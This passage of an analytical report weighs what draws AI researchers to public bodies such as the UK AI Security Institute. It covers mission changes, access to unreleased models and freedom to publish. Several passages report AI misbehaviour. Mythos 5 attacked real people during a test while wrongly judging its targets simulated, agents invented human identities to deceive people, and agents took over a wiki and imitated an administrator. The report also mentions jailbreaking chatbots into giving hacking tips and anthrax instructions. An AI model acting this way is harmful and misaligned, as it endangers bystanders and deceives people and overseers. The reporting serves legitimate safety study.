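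In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre. He left within days. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Washington Post reported that the department had asked him to resign, and that his removal came after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

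The Commerce Department gave a different account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the Daily Signal, reports that the department selected someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to "move in a different direction". It chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

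These accounts differ on whether Burns had actually started the job. They differ less on the reason, because the department did not give one. The Post's explanation fits the timing and the quarrel with Anthropic, but the public evidence for it is secondhand.

Potential recruits would still have cause to worry. Frontier AI researchers get their hands-on experience mainly at a handful of developers, and nobody can be sure which of these will be out of favour next year. If a past job at an out-of-favour company can lose someone a government post, the centre is ruling out some of the people it most needs. AISI, by contrast, treats the same background as a selling point.

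Fall resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* reported the resignation as abrupt, while a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement, as Mitchell quoted it, had simply called him the next director. Arvind Raman, the new head of the centre's parent institute, became acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there still wasn't one in November. Fall gave no public reason connecting his departure to the mission, so his resignation is weaker evidence than the Burns episode. But someone who accepted a job at the centre in mid-April would have been working under a third director by August.

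In October the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' summary of a report in The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The report also said that six months earlier, about when Burns lost the post, the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had also stopped publishing its research.

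The move could appeal to researchers who want influence. People who advise the White House directly may shape bigger decisions than people in a small office of the Commerce Department, and some observers told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence and money. But critics feared that politics would shape its findings, or that officials would soften them to suit the industry. Either would make the job much less attractive to a researcher who joined to tell the public the truth about dangerous models.

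A public body that changes nothing can still lose researchers who like its present mission, because they think the mission might change. Suppose a researcher values the attractions of a public job at £700,000 a year, just enough to cover the mid-career pay gap of £664,000. If they see a one-in-four chance that the job will soon lose those attractions, the expected value falls to £525,000, which no longer covers the gap.

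The Associated Press reported departures from the centre but not how many people left or why, and no public figures show whether applications fell. The centre's $10m budget would have limited its hiring in any case. The events of 2026 are good evidence of how a government can weaken the appeal of working for a public mission, but only weak evidence of how many recruits this drove away.

### AISI's change from "safety" to "security"

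The British government made a smaller change in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and the government told it to test models wherever they came from.

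Kyle also kept risks from the models themselves in scope, though the word "security" might have seemed to exclude them. He wrote that risks might come from the models as well as from people misusing them, and that the government could not afford to ignore this. The goal therefore stayed almost the same for a researcher like Irving, who was working on how humans might lose control of AI systems, but the institute was no longer the right employer for someone who wanted to work on discrimination by AI systems.

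Besley and Ghatak place possible missions on a line and assume that a worker's motivation falls with the square of the distance between the organisation's mission and the worker's ideal one. A small gap therefore reduces motivation very little, while a gap five times as large reduces it 25 times as much. On that view, renaming an institute whose staff already worked mostly on catastrophic risks should have had a small effect, felt mainly by the few whose topics it dropped.

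Later events are consistent with this. AISI's 15 listed hires by exception in the months after the change included its head of alignment, the field most closely associated with the old word "safety". In 2026 Irving wrote that his reasons for joining still held, although he thought the room for governments to act usefully had seemed to shrink before recently growing again. He did not link this to the new name.

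This evidence would not include people who were put off by the new name and never applied. AISI has not published application numbers from before and after February 2025. Developers' pay also rose sharply that year, so a fall in applications would be hard to attribute to the name. The safest conclusion is that the name change did not stop AISI from recruiting senior safety researchers.

The Trump administration sent a much stronger message four months later, when it removed "safety" from the US centre's name. Mitchell reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that standards would no longer limit innovators. Kyle, by contrast, had written that AISI would focus on the most serious risks from the technology. Lutnick's statement gave people who had joined to assess dangerous models a reason to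 wonder whether their employer still wanted them to. Deserranno's Ugandan applicants inferred a job's purpose from its advertised pay, and AI researchers can presumably infer it from a minister's statements.

### The mission in an international body

An international AI body would offer researchers a different mix of benefits, most obviously with less influence. AISI's staff meet the officials who will act on their advice, and Irving lists access to very senior government decision makers among the institute's main attractions. An international official would more often write for a council of member states, each of which would then decide what to do. Staff would also be barred from taking instructions from any government, which would make it harder to become one government's trusted adviser.

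An international body could offer researchers a wider remit than a national institute. Part of Irving's case for leaving DeepMind was that coordination between competing companies in more than one country lacked resources. A body with many member states could work on that problem directly. His example of early influence, the Seoul Commitments, came from an international summit, but he attended as part of the British delegation. At present, a researcher who wants to shape international agreements on AI may do best to join a national institute first.

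International work can also influence ministers. When Kyle justified keeping the risks from models themselves within AISI's remit, he cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment written for many governments and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But this influence is hard for the people who did the work to see, and someone deciding whether to give up several hundred thousand pounds a year may want more visible results.

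The other two parts of the mission should also help public bodies outside Britain recruit. Someone relieved to leave a developer would be as relieved in Geneva as in London. Belief in the goal does not seem to depend on serving one's own country, because AISI has recruited foreigners from the start. Davies is American, and Irving was returning to California when he left.

There is much less direct evidence about international staff. The recruitment in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia was all for local work, and Irving, Davies and Hogarth all describe a national institute. Davies gave up industry pay to work for another country's government, but he might not have done so for an organisation answerable to a hundred governments, which might be slower and less able to act on what he found.

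In theory, the terms of the mandate would matter a great deal. Besley and Ghatak show that when an employer and a worker disagree about the mission, the best bargain can be a compromise halfway between them, though this is still worse than if they had agreed from the start. The members of an international body would have to compromise with each other before it hired anyone. Some states would want it to test dangerous models, while others might care more about access to the technology. A researcher who wanted only to do the testing could end up far from the agreed mission, and in Besley and Ghatak's model the loss grows with the square of that distance.

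Answering to many governments also gives a body some protection. A change of administration replaced the leadership of the US centre, but no single election could do that to a body with many member states, although a large state could still threaten to withdraw its money. Besley and Ghatak conjecture that non-profits with endowments are more productive than those that depend on donors with their own agendas, because outside money can pull an organisation away from what its staff came to do. For an international AI body, multi-year funding commitments from members would have some of the same benefit as an endowment. They would give a researcher thinking of leaving a developer more reason to believe that the job will still be the same in three years.

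## Access to several companies' unreleased models

Researchers can work on making AI less dangerous at a developer, at METR or at AISI. AISI also lets them test new models from several rival companies before their public release. This access should appeal most to people who study how models behave. It is less useful to those who study how models work internally, because companies keep most of that information private.

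### What each side can see

A developer's researchers can work directly with a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns during training. They know what data went into it, and they can train new versions to see what changes its behaviour. AISI's staff mostly test models from outside, and companies do not tell them how they train and build their top models, according to The New York Times. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that some research goes most smoothly inside a company, such as full-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and full "white-box" work on the most capable models, which examines their inner workings as well as their answers.

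The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets round part of this problem by using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its 2026 advert for its model transparency team describes white-box experiments that look for misalignment a model's behaviour does not reveal. The advert also mentions recreating, in open models, the bad behaviour that can emerge when a model learns to cheat for rewards in training. But the best open models trail the best closed ones by several months.

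AISI's staff can see other things that a developer's staff cannot. The advertised job includes access to several companies' reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, which companies often show ordinary customers only in summary. The team also reviews developers' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

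When a model's written reasoning turns out not to match what it does, researchers at the company that built it can look for the cause in its training and try to fix it, while researchers at AISI can find out whether rival companies' models have the same problem.

### How AISI gets the models

No British law requires a developer to give AISI a model. The arrangement began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies agreed to a voluntary scheme that would let safety institutes test new models before release (Jersey Evening Post, *UK and US to partner on safety testing AI models*). The government has since signed separate memoranda, first with Anthropic (DSIT, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, 2025), then with OpenAI in July 2025 (DSIT, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*,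 2025) and Google DeepMind in December (DSIT, *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, 2025). Microsoft has also announced agreements with AISI and the US centre (Microsoft, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*).

| Developer | Date | Work with AISI | Wording on access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Continued research on capabilities and security risks | None |
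| OpenAI | July 2025 | Possible information-sharing programme and joint safety research | None |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Information exchange and joint research, for 36 months | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Tests of frontier models and safeguards | Collaborative testing |

The three government memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. They include little about how testing works, since most of their text covers public services, scientific research and computing infrastructure. Their wording does not reliably indicate what access AISI gets, since OpenAI and Anthropic promised no models in their memoranda but both gave AISI unreleased ones in 2026.

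All four companies are American for this purpose. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the party to its memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

Developers get free help from some of the best people in the world at breaking safeguards. Davies's team took about six hours to coax OpenAI's newest chatbot into giving hacking tips, The New York Times reported in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), joint work by AISI and the US centre led to concrete security improvements at both companies. Developers can also cite the tests when their safety is questioned. When the US government acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) listed AISI among the outside bodies that had spent thousands of hours in total attacking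 the model's safeguards.

A tester that depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests might go easy on them. Fortune (2025) raised this concern when AISI signed a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas, and AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists monitoring models' reasoning and studying AI's economic effects as the first joint projects. William Isaac, Google DeepMind's director of responsibility, told Fortune that no money would change hands, that the work looked at future questions instead of present models, and that the researchers would publish their results. He did not directly address AISI's objectivity. AISI's record so far is somewhat reassuring, since it says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Google's Gemini.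 But it could still be reluctant to complain when a company refuses to share a model.

### Two studies that needed several companies' models

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of leading open and closed models and measured how many months the open models lagged behind. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

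Governments can use this figure to plan. If a closed model gains a dangerous hacking skill in January, the latest result suggests that anyone could download a model with the same skill between May and August. Under the 2025 gap, that would have been between July and November. The estimate covers only hacking, and AISI's latest figure rests on two open models. It also depends on when companies release their models. If a developer holds back a closed model for three months, the gap will look three months shorter.

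A researcher at one developer could do some of this testing, because open models are free to download and rivals sell access to their released models. But commercial models often refuse to help with hacking, so an outsider's test may measure a model's safeguards more than its abilities. Government testers can sometimes avoid this problem. Under the US centre's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). People would also be slower to believe a company's ranking of its competitors than a government's.

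The second study shows why comparison helps to explain bad behaviour. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that victims rely on, against real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and studied models' actions and reasoning. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

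Anthropic's own staff could have run that part, probably with better tools. The researchers then found similar results in models from other providers, although the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. That makes it less likely that one company's training was the only cause. It also supports the paper's advice that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

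### The Claude Mythos Preview tests

The strongest example of what AISI can offer recruits came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

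The main test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to break into. This one required 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished the same range in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that no model had finished Cooling Tower before and that the new version also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

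Ten attempts are too few to measure progress precisely. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, an increase at least as large as the one from three successes to six would happen by chance nearly one time in five. The first success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement, because the success rate also rose on the other range.

Very few employers could offer this work to a specialist in AI and hacking. A researcher at OpenAI presumably could not have done it at any salary. Anthropic's own researchers could, and so could American government testers and the companies in Project Glasswing, the group of approved partners that Anthropic formed around the model. AISI's staff could publish their findings within a week and compare the model with a rival's within about a month.

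### How Washington cut access

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in response. It had received no detailed explanation, but understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor and said that other companies' public models could do the same things.

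The ban also applied to cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The administration allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after a Commerce Department review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). AISI was testing Mythos 5 again in July, when the security incident happened.

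The controls lasted 18 days, but the government still has the power to impose them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described them as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, the order in effect created a licensing regime that could eventually reach other developers. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported, citing CNBC, that by August the administration was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

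AISI lost access again in September, though no export controls applied. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not explain why. The UK government avoided criticising the company, and a spokesperson said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

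Politico reported a likely reason later that month. The White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless the US had already finished testing it.

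Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described the reported loss of access to these models as AISI's second blow in a month. Losing both developers more than halves the value of comparing companies, because it cuts the possible pairs among AISI's four formal partners from six to one, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

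The White House had reversed its request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times that cited a Telegraph report. American companies could again share models with AISI before release, but they were not required to.

In response to the September episode, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute dependent on companies' voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Britain could not seriously base any AI strategy on AISI beyond the next two years, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

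McBride's two years match the length of the temporary appointments that AISI gives many of its technical staff, so a recruit needs to worry less about access in 2030 than about interruptions before 2029. If every day of the June controls and every day from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to the October report is counted, the interruptions lasted about two months, or 8% of a two-year appointment. Other models remained available during that time, so a typical researcher lost less than someone who had joined specifically to test the strongest hacking model in the world.

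### How much the access is worth to a recruit

The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises "priority access to top models" on its home page, and its job advert lists pre-release access first among the resources on offer. AISI probably believes that access attracts people, but its advertising is only weak evidence that it does. Hogarth did not mention access among his reasons for joining, and Irving expected to lose some access by leaving DeepMind.

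Irving now thinks he overrated that loss. Outsiders can sometimes work without a company's models or defences. When AISI began studying AI control, which means keeping an AI system safe even if it tries to misbehave, no developer had defences in place to test, so AISI's researchers simulated some and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind. If Irving is right, a researcher gives up less by leaving a developer than many people at developers believe. But the argument also applies to METR or a university, so it doesn't give researchers a reason to choose AISI in particular.

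Other organisations can match much of this access. METR also tests frontier models, and several private organisations attacked Fable 5's safeguards alongside AISI before its release. The US centre may now have the broadest access. Besides its 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it has renegotiated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). For a few weeks in the autumn, White House policy also gave American testers access before AISI. Yet the centre has had trouble keeping its directors, so the best access does not make up for all of a job's other drawbacks.

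Access to several companies' unreleased models probably appeals most to certain specialists. It is more useful than one company's weights to researchers who build tests, attack safeguards or study whether monitors can trust a model's reasoning. A developer has more to offer researchers who study the internal workings of the largest models, and for them access is a further disadvantage that AISI's other benefits have to offset.

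### What companies would give an international body

AISI got its access as part of a close alliance between the UK and the US. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* set out plans for the two countries' institutes to share information, run tests together and exchange staff. The alliance did not prevent the interruptions in June and September, so a body with members outside it could hardly expect better treatment.

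The closest test case is ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which serves 27 countries, most of them American allies. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, about three months after AISI helped test the sister model, Fable 5, before launch. When ENISA began, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not have, according to The Next Web. This suggests that multinational bodies wait longer and get older models, but it is a single case, and the delay may partly reflect Anthropic's caution about any new partner.

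If a body's members included both the United States and China, developers in each country would have to assume that anything they showed its staff might reach the other country's government. They would probably offer only what they were willing to show the member they trusted least. That could mean released models, unreleased ones in a locked room on the company's premises, or just a set of test scores. Security vetting would help little, since neither government would accept the other's clearance.

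The June order shows how awkward access could become, because it depended on people's nationality. Taken literally, it allowed Davies, an American, to use Mythos 5 in London but barred his British colleagues. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. A similar order would split an international body's research teams by nationality, and few frontier researchers would give up a developer's salary for a job in which a foreign ministry could decide which of their colleagues may take part in the work.

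Arms control treaties already let states reject individual inspectors. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreement for countries in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency needs a state's consent before assigning it an inspector. The state can object to a person at any time, and the agency must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the agency's director general can take the matter to its governing board. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a proposed inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list of names. A state can also object later, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it can't object to anyone on that inspection team.

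States do use these rights. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several nuclear inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said this removed about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran, including some with unique knowledge of uranium enrichment.

An AI body with similar rules would face a worse version of this problem. States most want to keep out the inspectors who are most likely to notice something, and in AI these are often people who have worked for a rival country's developers. The United States might refuse a former DeepSeek researcher, and China a former OpenAI one. The body could send someone else, but far fewer people have the right experience than there are nuclear engineers. A refused researcher would keep the job but lose access to that country's unreleased models, which would remove much of the reason for taking it.

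### Proposals for a legal right of access

The simplest remedy is an agreement between governments. A University of Surrey paper on the June controls recommended that countries negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This addresses the right problem, since Anthropic was willing to serve its foreign users and Washington stopped it. But export controls rest on national security, and governments rarely give up the right to invoke it, so a guarantee would probably only make interruptions rarer and shorter. Domestic law can also oblige companies to cooperate, as the EU's AI Act does for the European Commission, but it cannot force another government to allow a model's export.

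Proposals for a global treaty go further, but some would give the treaty body's staff little contact with models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of AI training runs. Countries would check each other's compliance mainly by tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners use them. Inspectors would need legal access to data centres, but could do much of the job without studying how new models behave.

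*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, suggests an organisation that certifies countries instead of companies. It would check whether each country's oversight of AI met international standards, and members would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries. National regulators would deal with the developers, which avoids much of the conflict over secrets, and national institutes would do the hands-on testing. The organisation's staff would have to judge whether a regulator is competent, and some of them would have to be excellent researchers, but it could not promise them access to unreleased models such as the next Mythos.

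## Freedom to publish

Testing an unreleased model is a less attractive job if the tester can never describe the results. Researchers build their reputations on papers, and many who work on AI safety think a finding is useful only once other people can act on it. AISI lets its staff publish some of their work, but this helps it recruit only if AI developers let their own researchers publish less.

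### What publishing is worth in wages

The best measurement comes from biology. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern asked whether scientists accept lower pay from employers that let them take part in open science. Comparing average salaries at different employers can't answer this, because the best scientists can often get both high pay and the freedom to publish. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes, explains the model behind the study. With simpler symbols, the salary an employer offers is

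w = γb + γ(φp − α)S

Here γ is the scientist's ability and b is what a unit of ability is worth to any employer. S is 1 if the employer supports open science and 0 if it doesn't. Open science may also make staff more productive, by p per unit of ability, and the scientist can bargain for a share φ of that gain. α is how much the scientist values open science. If α is larger than φp, the open employer pays less.

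Suppose b is £100,000, φp is £5,000 and α is £25,000. A scientist with an ability of 1 would get £100,000 from a closed employer and £80,000 from an open one. A better scientist, with an ability of 1.3, would get £130,000 or £104,000. If the better scientist takes the open job and the other takes the closed one, anyone who sees only the two salaries will conclude that open science pays slightly more, even though the better scientist gave up 20% of the salary a closed employer would have paid.

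Stern avoided this problem by surveying biologists finishing their first postdoctoral job at leading universities and medical centres. Sixty-six of them had more than one offer, with 164 offers between them. Two offers to the same person reflect the same ability, so a difference in salary must come from the jobs. Open science had a clearly negative link with pay when Stern compared offers to the same person, but a small positive link that could easily have been chance when Stern ignored who had received each offer. The main estimate, −0.19 on the logarithm of salary, means that open employers offered about 17% less, which Williams rounds to 20%. The pattern held among offers from outside universities, so low academic pay does not explain it.

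The sample is small, and besides permission to publish, the study covered how strongly employers rewarded publication and whether the scientist could continue existing projects. Part of the discount may therefore reflect the freedom to choose one's own work, which AISI advertises separately as "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure".

Researchers also vary widely in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering about jobs that allowed publishing and better-paid jobs that did not. The median candidate wanted 18% more pay to give up publishing, and 24% put no value on it, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015). Among those most likely to look for research jobs in industry,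 more than a third would have given it up for nothing. For some others, almost no salary would have been high enough.

The students were choosing between hypothetical jobs, which is easier than turning down a real salary. Still, their median of 18% is close to the 17% that Stern found in real offers using a quite different method.

Candidates who trained at top universities or thought themselves especially able wanted more money than others to give up publishing. They also cost more to hire when publishing was allowed, so an employer that allows it cannot expect to get the best people cheaply.

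### Applying the estimates to AI researchers

The mid-career researcher in the earlier pay comparison could earn £791,000 at a developer and £110,000 at AISI. If the developer banned all publishing, a researcher with the median preference would be equally happy with a job at £670,000 that allowed it. Publishing would then be worth about £121,000 a year, under a fifth of the £664,000 that AISI's attractions have to make up. This assumes that the value of publishing rises in proportion to salary. If 18% of the AISI salary is a better estimate, publishing is worth only about £20,000 a year.

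No study has repeated Stern's comparison for AI researchers. The closest is *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and earnings for 42,000 AI researchers. Those who moved permanently from universities to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year afterwards, and their earnings rose 63% more than those of similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. The movers also gained things like computing power, so the difference in earnings doesn't measure how much they valued publishing. But the study does show that many AI researchers will accept publishing far less for a pay rise much smaller than the sevenfold difference in pay between a developer and AISI.

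Publishing can also lead to a better-paid job. In Wu, *Reveal or Conceal?*, a study of more than 40,000 computer scientists with doctorates, those who published at a conference were twice as likely to move to a top technology company the following year as similar colleagues who had not. Talent could explain some of that difference, since it helps researchers both publish and get job offers. To account for this, *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used a leading AI conference that makes its rejected submissions and referees' scores public, and compared accepted and rejected authors with similar scores and career histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top company within three years by 2 to 6 percentage points.

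Someone who publishes at AISI can accept low pay now as an investment in future earnings, which makes the job affordable to people who want to earn more later. But Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, an extended abstract on a survey of 1,400 young life scientists, warn that employees who publish mainly to advertise themselves may soon want higher wages or leave. People who publish because they want the results to be public have less reason to go.

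### What developers allow

For most of the past two decades, the big technology companies gave AI researchers considerable freedom to publish. Miserocchi and colleagues found that five years after joining Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM, people were publishing about 57% fewer papers than would be expected if they had followed the same path as those who took tenure-track university jobs. For AI papers the gap was 46%, yet these recruits produced more of the most highly cited AI papers. Some of the overall decline presumably reflects people who preferred building products to writing. The data end in 2023 and do not count OpenAI or Anthropic among the top companies.

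In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and that one could not imagine the company releasing the papers behind the transformer, the design used in modern language models, today.

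Some papers never came out, including ones with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look bad, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. All of these articles summarise the same newspaper report, so they amount to one piece of evidence, although that report draws on accounts from several people with direct experience.

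The reported motive for DeepMind's publishing restrictions was commercial, since papers can help rivals. DeepMind defended them by saying that clear rules stop researchers wasting time on papers they cannot release, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to *Shifting Tides*, a blogger's account of the Financial Times story. With that much output, a researcher whose topic has no commercial value may never notice the restrictions.

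Companies have also been slow to release information about safety. In 2025 Google published a six-page report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing a preview of the model. British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that Google would not confirm whether AISI had taken part in testing, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). A Google DeepMind spokesperson defended the company. In 2026 OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on tasks, at one point imitating an administrator's account. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, wrote that OpenAI seemed to have known about it for many months before it became public.

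These cases suggest that the appeal of freedom to publish depends on a researcher's subject. The papers that DeepMind reportedly blocked include unflattering comparisons between companies' models, which are also a large part of what AISI produces. Someone who compares how easily models help with hacking therefore gains a lot of freedom by moving to AISI, while someone who develops ways of interpreting a model's internal workings may gain almost none, because an AI company might be happy to publish that work, or even want to publish it to attract similar researchers.

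A rough formula for the draw is

d = V(a − c)

where V is the value to the researcher of publishing everything, a is the share of the researcher's work that AISI would let out, and c is the share that a developer would. With V at £121,000, a at 70% and c at 40%, the draw is worth about £36,000 a year. The percentages are invented, but the formula explains why a public institute should worry about its own secrecy as well as the companies'. If AISI's share fell to 40%, the draw would disappear, however much researchers valued publishing.

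### What AISI publishes

AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, promises "opportunities to publish and collaborate externally" and money for conferences. Government employers need to make this kind of offer. In an older survey of people with AI doctorates by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, only 31% would consider a government job, compared with 68% for a large company and 75% for a university. Most said research ownership was extremely important to them, and they rated government worse on it than large companies or universities.

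AISI's record supports the offer. It has published its Mythos Preview results, its comparison of open and closed models, and a study showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AI safety non-profits around the world use the evaluation tools AISI built for its own work.

AISI has also published information that embarrassed it. After the Mythos 5 incident in its July hacking test, it published a report describing agents that invented human identities to deceive people. By 25 August, the case had led Kahn (2026) to ask, in *A troubling rogue AI incident*, whether the institute was creating dangers of its own. The report is probably the best evidence that AISI's researchers can publish uncomfortable findings, though a single incident does not show how AISI treats all such findings.

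The New York Times reported that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. The newspaper agreed not to name a chatbot that AISI's testers had tricked into giving instructions for making anthrax. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that much of the institute's influence on policy happens behind the scenes, so some of its most useful work does not improve a researcher's public reputation.

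Researchers might not resent all of this secrecy. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, a strong majority thought that institutions in the field should review papers for potential harm before publication. A public body can easily explain to a researcher why it is withholding an anthrax recipe they extracted from a model, but it is harder to justify withholding a company's poor test score, particularly if the company asked it to.

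AISI staff are civil servants, so the Civil Service Management Code requires them to clear material in advance if it draws on official information or experience. The government therefore has the final say on their papers. The careers page doesn't specify who inside AISI approves papers or how long approval takes, so candidates would be wise to ask.

AISI's testers report problems to developers so that they can fix them, which means developers see many results before the public does. This is sensible, since publishing a working attack on a model with a hundred million users would help criminals, but it also gives companies a chance to object. The public record contains no example of a developer blocking an AISI paper. However, a developer may not need a formal veto, since AISI depends on its goodwill for access to models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. A manager who wants early access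 to the next Claude could soften a paper about the current one, and nobody outside would see the earlier draft. AISI's critical paper on Mythos 5 suggests that any such pressure has not kept out all criticism.

### How the US centre stopped publishing

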